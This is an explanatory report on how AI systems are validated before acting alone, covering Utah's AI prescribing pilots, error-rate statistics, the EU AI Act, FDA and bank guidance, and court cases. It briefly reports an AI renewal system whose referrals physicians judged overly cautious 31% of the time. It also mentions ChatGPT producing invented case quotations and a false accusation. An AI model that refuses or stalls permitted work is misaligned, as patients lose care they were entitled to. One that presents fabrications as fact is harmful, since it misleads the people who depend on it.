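A change to the system can require going back to an earlier stage of validation. Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions in Utah. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that when the system passed a case to a physician on clinical grounds, the physician called this overly cautious 31% of the time. A co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but the system would never have decided the newly approved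 kinds of cases alone, so its earlier record would not show how reliably it handles them. Physicians should go back to approving those cases beforehand, even if the system keeps deciding the rest alone.

The state has some control over such changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires written consent for changes to the approved protocol and allows the state to end the pilot at any time.

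### What 100 or 500 patients can show

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system grades the acne and chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. Fixed rules block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

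ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample. The company's account, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), differs somewhat. Two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions, the later reviews happen at least weekly, and the final sample is 10% of each month's prescriptions. The state's description largely matches the company's.

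The system can advance only if it has 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The table shows what a clean record could establish if every patient were an independent test and the reviewers missed nothing.

| Patients with no serious error | Highest error rate still plausible | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance if it is 1 in 10,000 |
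|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 74% |

After 100 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be one patient in 33. After 500, it could be one in 167, or about 600 patients if 100,000 people used the app. A serious error that affects one patient in 10,000 would almost certainly not appear in either stage. Some harm also takes time to develop, and the two stages can be as short as four and eight weeks.

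The 95% requirement is better at detecting frequent problems. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that, by Nolla's own figure, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% has a 79% chance of reaching 95% over 100 cases, while one with a true rate of 90% has a 6% chance. But the agreement rate counts a disagreement over which cream to use the same as a missed pregnancy, so the state also requires that the system miss none of the cases that its fixed rules should stop.

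Physicians' agreement with a system doesn't prove the system right, because physicians who see its recommendation first may go along with a wrong one, and they also disagree with each other. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and counting both reviews, at least one physician agreed with the system in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. A fairer test would also send a random sample of those renewals to a second physician.

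Doctronic's results also show why a system should be validated on the task it will perform. Before launch, the company said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). But renewing a prescription is a different task from drawing up a treatment plan, so the 91% figure is more relevant to renewals.

Utah has since tightened the requirements for Doctronic. The system could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of about 1.3 for each of its 191 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 for each group of medications and has removed two drugs from the list. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medications, faces stricter limits on disagreement. It needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the office. If physicians differ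 as often as they did over Doctronic's renewals, even a very good system could fail that test unless the reviewers mostly defer to it.

In the final stage, Nolla's reviewers will see few of the errors that remain. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 100. If 2% of prescriptions are wrong, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one. If one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, the sample has a 10% chance of including one of those. For these rare cases, the state depends on reports from patients and physicians. A severe adverse event suspends the system's autonomy and brings back full review. Patients are likely to report a painful rash, but a patient whose skin condition isn't acne may use the wrong cream for months and report nothing.

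These numbers are defensible for acne creams because the likely harms are mild, patients can stop the treatment, and they can message a physician at any time. But 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000 if the system chose it wrongly.

### Does reliability have to come before autonomy?

Rabanser and colleagues want agents to be proven reliable before use, as in aircraft certification. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable without supervision. They also warn that companies could game reliability scores, or use good ones to justify releasing an agent too early.

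The argument against requiring validation before use is that people make mistakes too, and that waiting also harms people. Most Utah counties have a shortage of mental health providers, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. On this view, an AI system that makes occasional errors could still save lives if the alternative is no treatment.

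These figures come from a company that sells the proposed solution, and its 30% figure includes patients who can't afford their medicine, whom faster renewals wouldn't help. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, since most measures of benefit were planned for later phases. The argument from delay is sound in principle, but the pilot hasn't yet shown how much delay it removes or how much that helps.

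In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, which the board had heard about only after the launch. It argued that each prescription renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand and that the system has to ask about side effects and interactions.

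The state's answer is convincing for the first phase, when patients are about as protected as before, provided the physicians really read the cases. It doesn't settle whether the system should later act alone. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* cites a March analysis in JAMA Health Forum that found meaningful safeguards in the Doctronic pilot but limited evidence from before its launch.

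Doing better than people is a reason to use an agent, but it isn't enough to justify removing the reviewer. Suppose a wrong decision costs $5,000, and a person working alone costs $30 a case and gets 1% wrong. The average cost is $30 plus $50 in losses, or $80. An agent that gets 2% wrong costs $100 in losses without a check, but only $35 with a $15 check that catches 80% of its errors. If a better model gets 0.5% wrong, half the person's rate, it costs $25 alone and $20 with the check. The agent is then far less expensive than the person even without a check, but checking it still saves $5 a case.

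The aviation analogy has a weakness as well. When regulators hold back a new aircraft, passengers can fly in an old one, whereas a patient who can't get an appointment may go without treatment. But a design flaw in an aircraft or AI system is present in every copy, a risk that individual physicians don't pose. An AI system with the same average error rate as physicians could therefore still harm many more people before anyone noticed.

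The human baseline also has to be measured. Utah's pilots compare the system's decisions with those of the reviewing physicians, but this doesn't show how often physicians make mistakes on their own or what happens to patients who wait. The state could find out by giving a random half of eligible patients access to the app, leaving the rest with ordinary care, and counting how many in each group recovered and how many were harmed.

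## What do laws and professional rules require?

Utah negotiated separate terms with each company it allowed to prescribe. Most rules instead cover a whole class of systems or a whole profession. The table lists the main ones as of December 2026.

| | System validation before use | Check of each output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required, against thresholds the provider chooses | Only for some biometric identifications, but people must be able to intervene | Law, with duties starting in December 2027 or August 2028 |
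| US medical devices that use AI | Usually required before sale | Depends on the device | In force |
| US decision-support software for clinicians | None, if the software qualifies for an exemption | The clinician must be able to review the basis for the advice | In force |
| US guidance on banks' statistical models | Generally before first use | None | Not enforceable, and excludes generative AI |
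| US examiners' framework for AI in national banks | Depends on the possible consequences | Depends on the possible consequences | Not enforceable |
| US court filings | None | Required of whoever signs | In force |

None of these rules is aimed at the airline's refund agent. It is mainly subject to the ordinary law of contract and negligence.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

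Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce risks, and to test the system before selling it or putting it into service. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider chooses the thresholds, but must do so before seeing the results. One developer of a loan-screening agent could require 99% correct decisions and another 90%, and both could argue that their threshold was appropriate. Over 10,000 applications, the first threshold would allow 100 wrong decisions and the second 1,000.

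Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* page doesn't specify whether the declared accuracy should be for single steps or whole tasks. A provider would probably prefer to publish step accuracy because it is usually higher.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act also requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently", which could mean giving the same result on repeated runs or keeping the same average over several years. An agent like Kimi-K3, which has mixed results on most tasks, might meet the second standard and fail the first. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions. Article 15 makes the Commission responsible for encouraging better benchmarks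 and measurement methods.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The law firm DLA Piper explains that overseers should be able to detect anomalies, override outputs and interrupt the system. Providers must make checking possible, but nobody has to check every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. According to the commentary *EU AI Act human oversight*, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, apart from some uses in policing, migration and border control.

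Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough, because the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. The trial in Pakistan supports their doubt, since planted errors misled even physicians trained to evaluate AI output.

Article 26 covers deployers, such as a bank that uses a loan-screening system. The bank has to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor how the system works, and suspend it if it appears to pose a risk. It also has to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Validation therefore continues after launch, although the article doesn't specify how many decisions the bank should examine.

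These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. *Article 113* now sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers, so the standards will largely determine what "appropriate" means. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

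Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, an applicant whom a lender refuses by automated means alone can generally demand that a human reconsider. This review checks the system's output, but only after the decision and only if the applicant asks.

### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats much medical software as a device, and the maker usually needs FDA authorisation before selling it. The evidence for authorisation covers one system and one intended use. For example, in 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. Before the trial, its makers set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of patients without the disease that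 it clears). The system achieved about 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

A medical device that changes after authorisation may need a new submission. Since 2022, US law has let makers avoid some of these submissions by getting a predetermined change control plan approved in advance. Under the FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024 and revised in August 2025, a plan should describe each planned change, set out the tests and pass marks it must meet, and assess its risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission. This suits a company that retrains its own model on new images, but it is less useful to one that builds on another company's language model, because the supplier may change the model in ways the plan does not cover.

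Congress exempted certain decision-support software from device rules in 2016, and the FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists the criteria for exemption, one of which excludes software that analyses medical images. Another, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

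The exemption in effect accepts a check of the output in place of validation of the system. Physicians who could read CORA's cited sources caught only about a third of its errors, which is a reason for caution. Software that gives one recommendation instead of several options leaves the clinician less to compare, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met.

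Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the revised guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. The next day, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026). Makers of regulated devices must still prove that their products work, but they have one fewer official explanation of how to do so.

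### Banks

American bank regulators have some of the most detailed guidance on validating models, but it doesn't cover language models. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". For the models it does cover, the guidance describes validation as generally taking place before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, a bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Validation includes examining the model's design and comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring continues afterwards. The guidance isn't enforceable, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

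The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of AI. In November the OCC (2026) released a framework for its examiners, called "Super Intelligence", that does cover generative and agentic systems. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. Under that principle, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

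Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that under the OCC's framework, a bank may assess each use before launch and after important changes, and may require human approval before an action takes effect. The framework creates no enforceable requirements.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for inspecting AI, which examiners may use.

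### Citations in court filings

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI and says that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. Neither the rule nor the opinion requires a law firm to validate an AI system before using it.

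In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. He had used ChatGPT to improve his writing and hadn't read the result closely before filing it. The court held that the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it. It refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the fake quotations either.

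Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions involving invented citations and similar AI errors. It held about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 by that November. Many involve people representing themselves. The count includes only errors that somebody caught, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI.

Checking a model's output works well for catching invented citations, which are easy to look up, but less well for catching real cases that don't support the argument.

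### Liability for wrong answers

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known early case about a company's chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, explained on another page of its website, didn't allow claims after travel.

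Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the website over another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It didn't say how much testing would have counted as reasonable care.

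A Georgia court reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ruling for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. It did so partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors, he hadn't believed the claim, and Walters hadn't shown negligence or any loss. Moffatt, by contrast, had asked a company about its own policy and spent money because of the answer, so a general warning is unlikely to protect an airline as well as it protected OpenAI.

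Responsibility can also extend to the software's supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday, whose software screened applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

None of these cases requires a company to validate in advance, but they give it a reason to, because it may later have to prove that it was careful. The incentive is weakest for small silent errors, because few passengers would sue over $50 even if they noticed it was missing.

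### Industries that set numerical targets

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, bases its reliability requirements on how much risk is tolerable. If a chemical tank would overfill once every ten years without protection, and its operator will accept an overflow once every 5,000 years, the automatic shut-off can fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. That puts the shut-off in the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels.

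| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

If every mistake were dangerous, an agent that mishandled one request in 50 would fall within the lowest level. Aviation guidance also sets stricter limits for more harmful failures. Failures that would greatly reduce safety should occur less than once in ten million flight hours, and catastrophic ones less than once in a billion.

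These targets apply to a safety function or an aircraft system as a whole, and engineers can calculate much of the overall failure rate from how often physical parts fail. But DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, including ones for requirements and testing, and states that meeting them doesn't imply any particular failure rate. So even aviation doesn't assign its software a measured failure rate, partly because testing can't show rates that low.

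### Why AI rules rarely set a number

A single law such as the AI Act covers exam marking, hiring and border control. A 1% error rate could be excellent for one of these and unacceptable for another, and people may disagree about what counts as an error when judging a job applicant. Models also change quickly, so if legislators had set a minimum accuracy in 2023, it might already be far too low.

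Without a single required score, regulators can set a standard suited to each system's use, as the FDA did with IDx-DR and Utah did with its 95% agreement requirement. A shared score would also encourage some developers to train their systems for the test.

When a law asks only for "appropriate accuracy", a buyer can't easily compare two systems, and a regulator may struggle to show that a threshold was too low until someone has been harmed. Small companies also have to guess what will satisfy the authorities. A rule could solve part of this without setting a pass mark by requiring providers to publish the failure rate on whole tasks, the number of independent tests, and the upper bound those tests support. A hospital would learn far more from "No failures in 100 tests, so up to 3% may fail" than from "appropriate accuracy".

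### Steps that nobody sees

Suppose a bank's AI agent reads a loan applicant's payslip, calculates her yearly income, looks up her credit record and recommends a decision. It treats two weeks' pay as a month's and so calculates her yearly income at less than half the real figure. The loan officer sees only a recommendation to refuse the loan because her income is too low.

The OCC's framework comes closest to addressing this. It explicitly covers agents and suggests considering factors such as which systems an agent can reach, whether its actions are reversible and how it depends on other systems. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may include watching an agent in real time and looking for rare events that could cause serious harm. But the framework doesn't require banks to do any of this.

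The FDA's exemption for decision-support software would be stricter in one respect, because a clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation. It would be hard to argue that the clinician could do so if a medical agent worked through 20 steps and displayed only a summary. However, the exemption doesn't apply to loans, and it doesn't require the clinician to do the review.

Assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26 would apply to this agent even though they don't mention agents. From December 2027 the bank will need a trained person who can override the refusal, and logs that may help it find the misread payslip if the applicant complains. Those articles don't require anyone to compare the payslip with the calculated income before the refusal goes out.
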